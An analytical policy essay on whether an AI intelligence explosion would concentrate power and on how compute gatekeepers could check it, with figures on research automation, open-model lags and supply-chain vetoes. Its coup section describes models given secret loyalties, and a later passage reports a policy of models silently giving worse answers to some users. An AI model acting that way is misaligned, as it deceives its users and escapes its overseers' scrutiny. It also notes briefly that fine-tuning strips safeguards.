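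Davidson considers the need to run experiments the best objection to a fast software explosion, but not a decisive one. AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also focus on improving prompts and tools, which takes little compute. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1 in their model, between the two sides' positions.

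Another difficulty is that some algorithms help only on larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that gap comes from the algorithms themselves, a laboratory with fixed compute might discover excellent methods and be unable to use them. But developers may have found methods that suit large machines because they were working on large machines.

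This dispute affects how well gates would work. If the need to run experiments limits research, a leader needs more chips to pull away, and a gatekeeper can slow it by refusing to supply them. If software progress can feed itself, the leader can pull away using chips it already has. Refusing to sell it more would then come too late, and somebody would have to cut off compute already in use. Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on amounts of compute would quickly become outdated in a software explosion. A decisive lead is therefore most plausible where gates are least likely to prevent it.

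### How much research AI does now

The evidence on research automation in late 2026 comes largely from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not mean proportionally more research. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues, who report all these figures, also note that models still do poorly on complex debugging.

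Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run AI coders grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, which shows at least that the company considers them a worthwhile use of its chips.

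Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this amounts to acceleration that could sustain itself without more people or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They estimate that software efficiency doubles about once for each doubling of research effort, so the acceleration sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

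The observed gain was about 9% per point, compounded. This figure spreads a fourfold gain over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the METR survey's range would give only 2% to 4% per point. Reaching the threshold would take roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

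But the threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, as one study of training found. Another estimate in the same paper, covering every stage of development, is tenfold a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. So the finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable given the poor data, but it could change soon. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return from better models has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

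Even a self-sustaining loop might improve AI only at a narrow range of tasks. AI improves fastest at tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and some of these leave little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts for this reason, stalling when it reaches work that AI does not yet speed up. A laboratory could then have a huge lead in optimising algorithms, a modest one in running a business, and an even smaller one in running a military campaign.

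### From a technical lead to a decisive one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as one great enough for complete world domination. To judge whether the leading project could gain one, he compares the length of its lead with the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. If that transition takes days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and at intermediate speeds either outcome is possible.

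Davidson and Houlden's forecasts fall in between. They give about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at the recent pace if AI advanced three times as fast, and two and a half years if it advanced ten times as fast. Nine months would be a valuable advantage over a competitor but hardly enough to subdue a nuclear-armed state. Two and a half years might be enough if the AI at that stage could design weapons or disable an enemy's defences, and if the leader had time to build and use what the AI designed.

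Time to build may be the harder requirement. In Davidson and Houlden's illustration, six years of progress turns 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million far better ones, each thinking four times as fast. But making weapons or medicines also takes laboratories, materials and tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies an equation much like the one above to technology in general, and gives intellectual labour a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of American spending on research and development. With that weight, multiplying intellectual labour by 1,000 while holding everything else fixed multiplies research effort by about 126 (1000^0.7). The true figure would be lower if physical tests are hard to replace, and factories would still have to be built afterwards.

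The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until 1949 but did not use this monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. It had few weapons at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons not to start another war. A lab or state with a decisive lead in AI might also decline to use it, but everyone else would then depend on its restraint.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

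The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes economic, military, political and ideological power, and these usually belong to different people. A billionaire, for example, cannot order troops into a city. People who hold any of these kinds of power also depend on many others to carry out their decisions. A coup fails if enough soldiers stay in barracks, and a president who wants to ignore an election result needs officials willing to go along.

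AI could remove that dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power, and describes three ways this becomes easier. A head of government could replace human staff with AI that is openly loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone inside a developer could give models a secret loyalty, which those models might pass on to any later models they build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, persuade and hack while everyone else has only weaker systems.

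A rapid explosion makes the last two easier. When AI does the research, fewer employees see what goes into a new model, and the company may have its most capable version for months before outsiders know about it. Cunningham and colleagues expect institutions to lag behind during rapid progress, and warn that political elites could use a temporary gain in power to capture those institutions.

A coup requires a smaller lead than dominating the world does, so it is possible even if rival states keep up. The plotters have to overcome the army, courts and voters of only one country, and a technical advantage far too small to defeat China might be enough to take control in Washington. But if that country had most of the world's compute, success at home would also give the plotters much of the power they needed abroad.

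A seizure of power could also fail at several points. Where armed forces still rely on human pilots, mechanics and guards, those people can refuse orders. Plotters would find it harder to gain full control if an army bought its AI from several suppliers or required several people to approve consequential orders. Developers can train models to refuse unlawful orders and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. None of these measures involves limiting compute, and they would be useful with or without compute controls.

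AI can also concentrate power when no company has a decisive lead. If several equally advanced companies sell AI that does most jobs, workers lose the ability to strike or withhold their skills, and income moves to the owners of the machines. Controls that only keep the leading developers close in capability would not address this problem.

### Profits that buy more compute

A company with the best model can charge more for it or sell more of it, and then buy more chips to train a better one. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-evident that this loop is already operating. By their figures, it would sustain itself without any AI researchers if each extra point on the capabilities index raised a developer's budget by more than about 15%. This leaves aside the data that money can also buy. Nobody has a good estimate of how much each point actually raises budgets. Developers' revenue has grown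 about threefold a year, but investors fund most of their spending, so an early leader could benefit from expected profits long before it earned them.

The returns could grow much larger once AI can do most jobs. Davidson pointed out in 2023 that running a limited chatbot ten times more cheaply makes little difference to the economy, but doing the same with AI that can replace skilled workers is like expanding a workforce from 30 million to 300 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid technological progress will lead to an "industrial explosion", a sustained acceleration in the growth of industry. If one company owned the AI behind it, it could come to own much of the new industry too.

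This process is slower than software research because it depends on new chips and data centres. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Customers are slow as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

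Competition may stop the loop in which the leader's profits buy compute for better models. If customers can switch to a model that is nearly as good for half the price, the leader loses its profits and can't buy the extra compute. Profits then go to whoever owns the scarce input, perhaps Nvidia or TSMC, which are already gatekeepers. Money accumulates in the first lab only if its models stay clearly better, or customers find it hard to leave, for long enough to pay for the next round of chips.

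### A state takes over the leading laboratory

A government has an army, police and courts, which a laboratory lacks, but it may have no good models of its own. It could gain them by taking control of the leading developer. It could do this without nationalising anything, by making the company a defence contractor, putting officials in charge of security, and reserving the best models for its own agencies. If the US government did this to all five leading American developers, the effective number of holders among them would fall from about 4.5 to 1.

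A company's technical lead gives its government a reason to take control of it. If officials believe that the company's next model could decide a war, they will not want private managers to control it, and they will fear that a rival state might steal it. A fast intelligence explosion also leaves little time to pass a law setting limits, so a takeover would probably rest on emergency powers with few conditions attached. Chip export controls would not prevent this, because the same government administers them and its authority over domestic companies doesn't depend on them.

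The takeover could fail if the government doesn't learn how capable the models are until the company has released them, if a court blocks the seizure, or if researchers resign. Resignations would hurt the government less as AI does more of the research. The takeover also wouldn't give the government a decisive lead if foreign developers were close behind. Other states might respond by pooling their own chips or sabotaging the data centres, and a government that expects this may prefer to slow down together with its rivals, as Amodei has since proposed for the industry.

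Even a successful government takeover need not put one person in charge. A legislature that controls the budget, inspectors with access to the models, and agencies with separate chains of command can divide power within the state. These checks have to be working before the government gets the models, because afterwards the officials in charge could use AI to do the work of anyone who refused to cooperate.

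## Whether power would spread instead

A technical lead brings lasting power only if rivals stay behind for long enough, and many people expect that they won't. They think the leader's discoveries will leak within months, someone will soon give away a model that is nearly as good, and no company or state will stay ahead long enough to subdue the others. Competition alone would then keep power from concentrating, and controlling access to compute would only create powerful gatekeepers.

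### How followers catch up

Copying a discovery takes fewer resources than making it, partly because the follower already knows that it works. Epoch AI describes several ways ideas spread from laboratories with a lot of compute to those with little. Researchers gossip or change jobs, and outsiders piece a method together from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories followed with their own.

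Distillation is a more direct form of copying. The term now means using a stronger model's outputs to teach a weaker one, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The follower sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to predict the answers. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, report that Anthropic traced over 16 million such exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its gains to distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of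 it.

Followers also gain by waiting. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* gives a second-hand account of DeepSeek releasing a strong base model and other Chinese laboratories closing the remaining gap through further training, once they can get the right inputs. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell specialised datasets and practice tasks for far less a few months after the leading laboratories have paid a premium for them.

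Open-weight models then make the results available to everyone else. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI chips. An organisation elsewhere can still download a small model and adapt it on ordinary servers. Running costs also fall quickly. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold. If the price of other capabilities falls in the same way, what one company can do this year will be cheap for thousands of organisations in two or three years.

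### The case for open models

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument against restricting access to AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which leaves little room for a sudden decisive lead. They argue that policies limiting who can obtain powerful AI, which they call "nonproliferation," become harder to enforce as the cost of building any given capability falls. They also think these policies do harm even when they work, because with fewer suppliers, power is more concentrated and a flaw in one model affects everything that depends on it.

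Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to cope with harm whichever model causes it. This doesn't require anyone to decide who may have a model. A model can't detect whether the persuasive email it writes will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, but an email filter can block a phishing message and a bank can require a second proof of identity. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

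Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, adds a political objection. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, and withdrew the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He also thinks that secrecy harms safety, because medicine and aviation became safer when many people could look for mistakes. He proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share state-of-the-art models and frontier-scale compute, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories. An absence of controls would not be enough to create this commons, because its chips would have to come from public money or a deliberate allocation of compute.

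The main drawback of open models is that dangerous uses spread along with useful ones. Gomes accepts this and cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to strip the safeguards from an open model.

Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness wherever customers may fine-tune them (train them further on their own data). The ten-example attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. Gomes is right about the safeguards, but OpenAI can still inspect training data, close an account and withdraw a model. Nobody can do these things with a copy on a private computer.

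A better reply, which Gomes makes, is that restrictions drive users to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unauthorised tools, where regulators see less. As evidence, he cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules, but not that evasion does more harm than the rules prevent.

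Building resilience also takes time, which the lag between closed and open models can provide. If a closed model reveals a new way to attack software, defenders can use the time before an open model catches up to repair the most exposed systems. A few months may be enough for urgent software repairs, but not for developing and distributing a vaccine against an engineered virus. The case for openness therefore depends on both the danger and the length of the lag.

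Gomes wants open models to be governed. He proposes chips that keep verifiable records of training runs and limit the compute available to jobs without such records, under an international body comparable to the nuclear inspectorate. This would be a fairly strong form of compute gatekeeping. A government can therefore let model parameters circulate freely while controlling large amounts of compute, and someone who favours open models need not oppose all compute gatekeeping.

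### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 successive leaders from February 2024 to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

These leads belong to individual models, and companies stay ahead for longer. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI led without a break from September 2024 to late March 2025, first with o1-mini and then with o1, and again from April to November 2025 with four models in a row. Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another, or about once every three months since GPT-4 lost its lead. Some changes are too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even within the margin of error.

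Power can stay concentrated even when the lead changes often. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could overtake each other every month while everyone else fell further behind. Such turnover counts against the prediction that one laboratory will dominate, but whether power spreads more widely depends on how quickly others reach the level of these few.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. If an open model counts as having caught up only when its score is higher, the 2026 lag rises to six months.

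Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives newer figures based on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. He measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released the parameters a month before, the lag was only 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so figures from release day make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

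Other estimates cover single models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an Epoch AI report on GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. A Council on Foreign Relations discussion describes a government assessment of Kimi K3.

| Source | Who is behind whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
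| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the closed frontier, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, behind the closed frontier, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 behind Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Kimi K3 behind American models in cyber capabilities | about 6 months |

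All of these gaps are backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward gap matters more to anyone who fears a dominant leader, but estimating it requires a forecast. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 index points between open and closed models and puts progress at the frontier at 14 points a year. As a rough estimate, an open developer improving at that rate would need about seven months to reach today's frontier.

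Public tests probably make followers look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's measure, and Moonshot called it comparable to the best American models. The US and British governments jointly assessed it as about six months behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more for coercion than a general score does.

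Even so, followers have come very close to the leaders. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it wouldn't take that long. On Raschka's index, Moonshot matched Fable in November, sooner than Musk had predicted.

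### How far behind China would be on its own

The lag figures don't measure how much of China's progress depends on American work. ChinaTalk tried to estimate this in a December 2026 analysis, to predict what would happen if the United States slowed down. The analysis uses "drafting", a cycling term for riding in another rider's slipstream, to mean everything a follower gains from being close behind. These gains include distillation, proven methods, cheaper data, theft and gossip.

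The analysis combines Epoch AI's figure of a seven-month average lag with an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of how far behind China would be if it couldn't distil American models. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates from past growth in capabilities with compute that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates from limited evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States.

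These figures may agree less well than they appear to. ChinaTalk puts the true American lead about two months above what public releases suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. But if China is really nine months behind and compute alone explains a 13-month lead, copying saves China only four months. ChinaTalk instead puts the saving at somewhat more than six and a half months, since IFP counts only distillation. Without copying, China would then be more than 15 months behind, which is more than the compute figures imply. The estimate shows that copying matters, but it is too rough to establish whether copying accounts for a third of the potential gap or half of it.

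One objection is that Chinese laboratories make better use of each chip. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* replies that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements, and that American companies also learn from Chinese discoveries. It also argues that other resources don't offer China an obvious shortcut. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

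ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government limits how much compute the laboratories may use, or how far they may automate their own research. The analysis finds that this would cost a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, as this reasoning implies, halving American compute would reduce the 13 months to about 9.75:

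13 × log 8 / log 16 = 9.75

Cutting American compute by three-quarters would leave the United States with a lead of six and a half months before accounting for copying. If copying always closes half the lead, the United States would still be about three months ahead. If it closes a fixed six and a half months, the lead would be gone. The argument for a unilateral slowdown is therefore much safer for moderate cuts than for deep ones.

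In the other scenario, laboratories keep building but test new models for longer before releasing them. An extra six months of testing would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might hold or widen. ChinaTalk adds that the American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

This matters for gates because people often argue that the United States can't restrain its own laboratories without giving China the lead. If ChinaTalk is right, a government could refuse the leading American laboratory some compute and still keep a foreign rival from overtaking it. Release delays are less reassuring because they would leave the best models for longer with the few people who run the laboratory, which is what someone planning to seize power at home would want.

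Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and says its defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. But some resellers of Claude access in China sell their customers' conversations as training data. In programming, a customer sees which files the model edits and which commands it runs, so a rival can learn from these actions without seeing the reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have copied most and come closest in coding. But Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* finds that the American advantage in coding agents is large and doesn't seem to be shrinking. The disagreement matters because better coding models help build their successors.

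### Why short leads do not settle the question

Epoch AI's comparison of leaders starts five months after the first broad American chip restrictions of October 2022, so every lead in these data arose under those controls. The figures can't show what would happen without gatekeeping. With freer access to chips, Chinese developers would probably have been closer to the leaders, which supports the prediction that power spreads. But lifting the controls could also let an American company sell or build more abroad and grow faster than anyone else.

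Chinese companies also got around the controls. Mint reports an IFP estimate that they get nearly a quarter of their compute through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. So the seven-month lag arose under partial controls, with a lot of copying and evasion. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories stayed close because of loopholes and distillation. It competes with those laboratories and has an interest in saying so, but 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reaches much the same conclusion.

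Copying depends on what the leader releases, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. If the leader used its best model mainly for its own research, the lag between released models could stay at four months while the real lag grew to a year. Epoch AI gives unreleased models as one reason its figures may understate the gap. Leaks and theft would still spread some of what the laboratory knew, though with more delay.

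Open release is also a choice, and Chinese companies publish most of the best open models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether Beijing will license, lock down or freely allow a model as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals stopped releasing parameters, the best open model would be Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would grow from 93 days to 177 on Raschka's December figures. Financial pressure might also lead them to stop. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and it is hard to close that gap by giving models away.

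Finally, automated research could make a lead of the same number of months a much larger advantage, although it could also help followers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers can lock in the gains from each American model they distil just as AI begins to speed up research, and notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. A laboratory that copied an automated researcher would gain researchers as well as a method. But it would need chips to run them, and with a sixteenth of the leader's compute it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

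### What would tell the two predictions apart

The two predictions differ most clearly on four measurements.

| What to measure | If power spreads | If power concentrates |
|---|---|---|
| Time from one laboratory's first internal use of a capability to a rival's | Stays close to the public lag | Grows while the public lag stays short |
| Gap in index points as AI does more of the research | Stays near 8 | Widens, even if the lag in months does not |
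| Changes of leader among companies | Continue every few months | Stop, and one company leads for a year or more |
| China's lag after it loses foreign compute and distillation | Stays near 7 months | Moves towards 13–14 months |

The internal lag is the most useful of these and the hardest to obtain. Laboratories know when they first used a model, but outsiders usually see only the release date. Regulators could require developers to report internal dates and test results, even confidentially. Without such reports, a long stretch of near-equal public scores would be weak evidence that power was spreading.

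Evidence on China's lag should arrive in 2027. The American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and VOA reports that some data-centre operators already serving Chinese companies need permission by 17 February to continue. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is already late. If Moonshot lost all its foreign compute, it might go from a major release every six months to less than one a year. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months.

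A longer lag would refute the claim that ideas alone keep followers close. It wouldn't show that power concentrates without gates, since tighter gates would have helped cause the lag. The order of the delays could help distinguish the causes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation has an earlier effect, mainly on the further training behind intermediate updates, while losing remote compute hurts the large training runs behind flagship models. If the updates are delayed first, Chinese developers depended heavily on distillation. If the updates continue and only the flagships are late, chips were the tighter limit, and lifting the controls would bring China closer to the frontier again.

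## Who the gatekeepers are and how independent they are

The controls on Chinese developers depend on companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make nearly all the best chips and the machines that print them. Each of the five governments can block some exports that buyers could not easily get elsewhere, which is roughly what distributed gatekeeping requires. But gatekeepers can check one another only if they decide independently, and the US government has legal or practical ways to direct most of the others.

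### The holders, stage by stage

| Gatekeeper | What it can refuse | Who could replace it | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Extreme ultraviolet machines, parts and repairs | Nobody; Nikon and Canon make only older types | The Dutch government; the US, through American parts |
| TSMC | Fabrication of leading AI chips | Samsung and Intel, in part and after long delays | Taiwan's government; the US, through American tools |
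| SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | High-bandwidth memory | One another, if they have spare capacity | South Korea for the first two; the US for all three |
| Nvidia | Chips, software and an early place in the queue | AMD, Google and Amazon; Huawei inside China | The US |
| Google | Its TPU chips, rented compute and its own models | Nvidia for chips, other hyperscalers for rental | The US |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | Rented compute | One another, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave | The US; the host country of each data centre |
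| US government | Licences for American technology and much foreign technology made with it | Nobody | Congress and American courts |
| Dutch government | Licences for ASML's machines | Nobody, for the newest machines | Nobody by law; the US by pressure |
| Japanese government | Licences for chipmaking machines and chemicals | A few suppliers elsewhere | Nobody by law; the US by pressure |
| South Korean government | Licences for memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Micron's suppliers and licensers, in part | Nobody by law; the US by pressure |
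| Taiwanese government | Permits for TSMC's exports | Samsung's and Intel's home governments, in part | Nobody by law; the US by pressure |

A refusal by ASML or TSMC does the most damage, because no other company could take over their work quickly. A chip designer that TSMC turned away would have to redesign its chip for another factory's process and then wait for capacity. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, so a customer refused by one can try the other two. But when all three have sold out, each can decide which customers go without.

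The United States can put pressure on every company in the table. Its main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced chip factory uses American tools. One version of the rule covers advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reports that the US government added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

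American rules also restrict which customers a Taiwanese factory may serve. Since November 2026, foundries such as TSMC have needed a US licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the US government recognises the chip's designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers based in Israel cannot become authorised, so any that lack approved status face immediate disruption. The restriction applies even though Israel is a close American partner and TSMC may have no objection to these customers.

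The allied governments of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands have their own licensing laws and could refuse requests from Washington. But all four depend on the United States for their defence, the Netherlands through NATO, so they are most independent on matters that Washington does not care much about.

### Gatekeepers with interests of their own

Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains frontier models and rents compute to Anthropic, a competitor. It could refuse a rival for commercial reasons and call the refusal a safety measure, or keep serving a reckless customer for the revenue. An outsider would have trouble telling either decision from one made in good faith. Amazon and Microsoft have the same conflict to a lesser degree, since both develop models and rent compute to other developers.

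The conflict matters even more if Google is the developer that others need to restrain. Google doesn't need Nvidia's chips or another company's cloud, so a refusal by either would hardly slow it. TSMC and the memory makers could stop its supply of new chips, and the US government could order it to stop, but the compute Google already owns, roughly a quarter of the world's total, would keep running. Google, the developer with the most chips, therefore faces far fewer effective gatekeepers than the table suggests.

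Nvidia trains some models too, but its main interest is selling chips. It depends on a few very large customers, several of which design chips to replace Nvidia's. A discussion published by ChinaTalk links Nvidia's interest in smaller Asian cloud companies and in China to fear of that dependence. A company with that motive has reason to spread compute more widely but also to ask few questions about where its chips end up.

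### What vetoes and majorities do

Simple arithmetic shows why independence matters. Suppose five gatekeepers each have a 10% chance of being captured, meaning that an interested party can get them to give the wrong answer. Gatekeepers who aren't captured always judge correctly, and the capture of one doesn't make the capture of another more likely. The group can err in two ways, by refusing a buyer who should get chips or by approving a project that should be refused.

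If any one of the five can refuse, wrongful approvals are very rare but wrongful refusals are common. A harmless buyer gets chips only when all five are free of capture. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of a wrongful refusal is 41%. A dangerous project has to capture all five, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

Now let three of the five decide. Either mistake requires at least three captured gatekeepers:

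10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 0.9%.

The numbers 10 and 5 are how many ways there are to choose three and four gatekeepers, respectively, out of five. Majority voting cuts wrongful refusals from 41% to 0.9%, but it raises wrongful approvals from almost nothing to 0.9%.

Suppose next that one government directs all five gatekeepers half the time, and that the government has a 10% chance of being captured. During that half, all five vote as the government directs. The chance of either mistake under majority rule becomes 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.856%, or about 5.4%.

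| Approvals needed | Wrongful refusal, all independent | Wrongful approval, all independent | Wrongful refusal, one government in charge half the time | Wrongful approval, one government in charge half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Common command does the most harm to the veto system. It raises the chance of a wrongful approval from one in 100,000 to one in 20, and stricter voting rules can't lower it, because the government can order all five gatekeepers to approve.

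A government can have this effect by directing only some of the gatekeepers. If it permanently controls two of the five votes, the chance of a mistake under majority rule is about 2.8%. If it controls three, the chance is 10%, the same as if that government decided alone.

These figures overstate how well gatekeeping works, for two reasons. Capture is rarely independent, since the same lobbying campaign or war scare can sway several governments at once. And 10% is far too low when the dangerous project belongs to the directing government, which will approve it. A government that directs everyone half the time would then get its way at least half the time under any of these rules. The arithmetic therefore supports using gates to check a private laboratory much more than to check the United States.

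The real supply chain resembles a series of vetoes, because a buyer needs every stage. Competition within a stage softens this. Three memory makers, each with a 10% chance of capture, all wrongly refuse the same customer only 0.1% of the time. In a chain with one lithography company, one foundry, three memory makers and two chip designers, the chance that some stage is wholly closed to an innocent buyer is

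1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.20.

Nearly all of that 20% comes from the two stages with a single supplier. A second company able to match TSMC would reduce wrongful refusals, but it would also give a dangerous project another potential supplier.

### Chip licences that need several keys

Engineers could in principle build one of these voting rules into on-chip licences, so that each renewal would need signatures from, say, three of five states. They could use an existing cryptographic method called a threshold signature scheme, in which each state holds a share of a signing key and at least three states must combine their shares to produce a valid signature.

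If the states fail to agree, the outcome depends on the default. If chips need regular licence renewals, a state can refuse by doing nothing, and three states doing so could shut down data centres around the world. The designers could instead let chips run until three states sign an order to stop. But the owner might block that order by disconnecting the chip from the outside network, whereas an expired licence stops the chip whether or not it is connected.

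Dividing the licence keys among several holders would still leave some forms of control concentrated. A chip's manufacturer usually signs the low-level software that runs on it, so someone who could force Nvidia to sign a false update might bypass the licence. The country that hosts a data centre also has physical access to the chips. Since most of the world's compute is in the United States, the American government would have far more opportunity to tamper with the locks than the other four key-holders.

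The hardware is far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative. Cloud providers can already report chip-hours and power use from their billing records. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tries to hide it, but researchers have not systematically tested it against attempts to hide training. Identity checks on cloud customers need only some further engineering, though a customer can split its work among providers.

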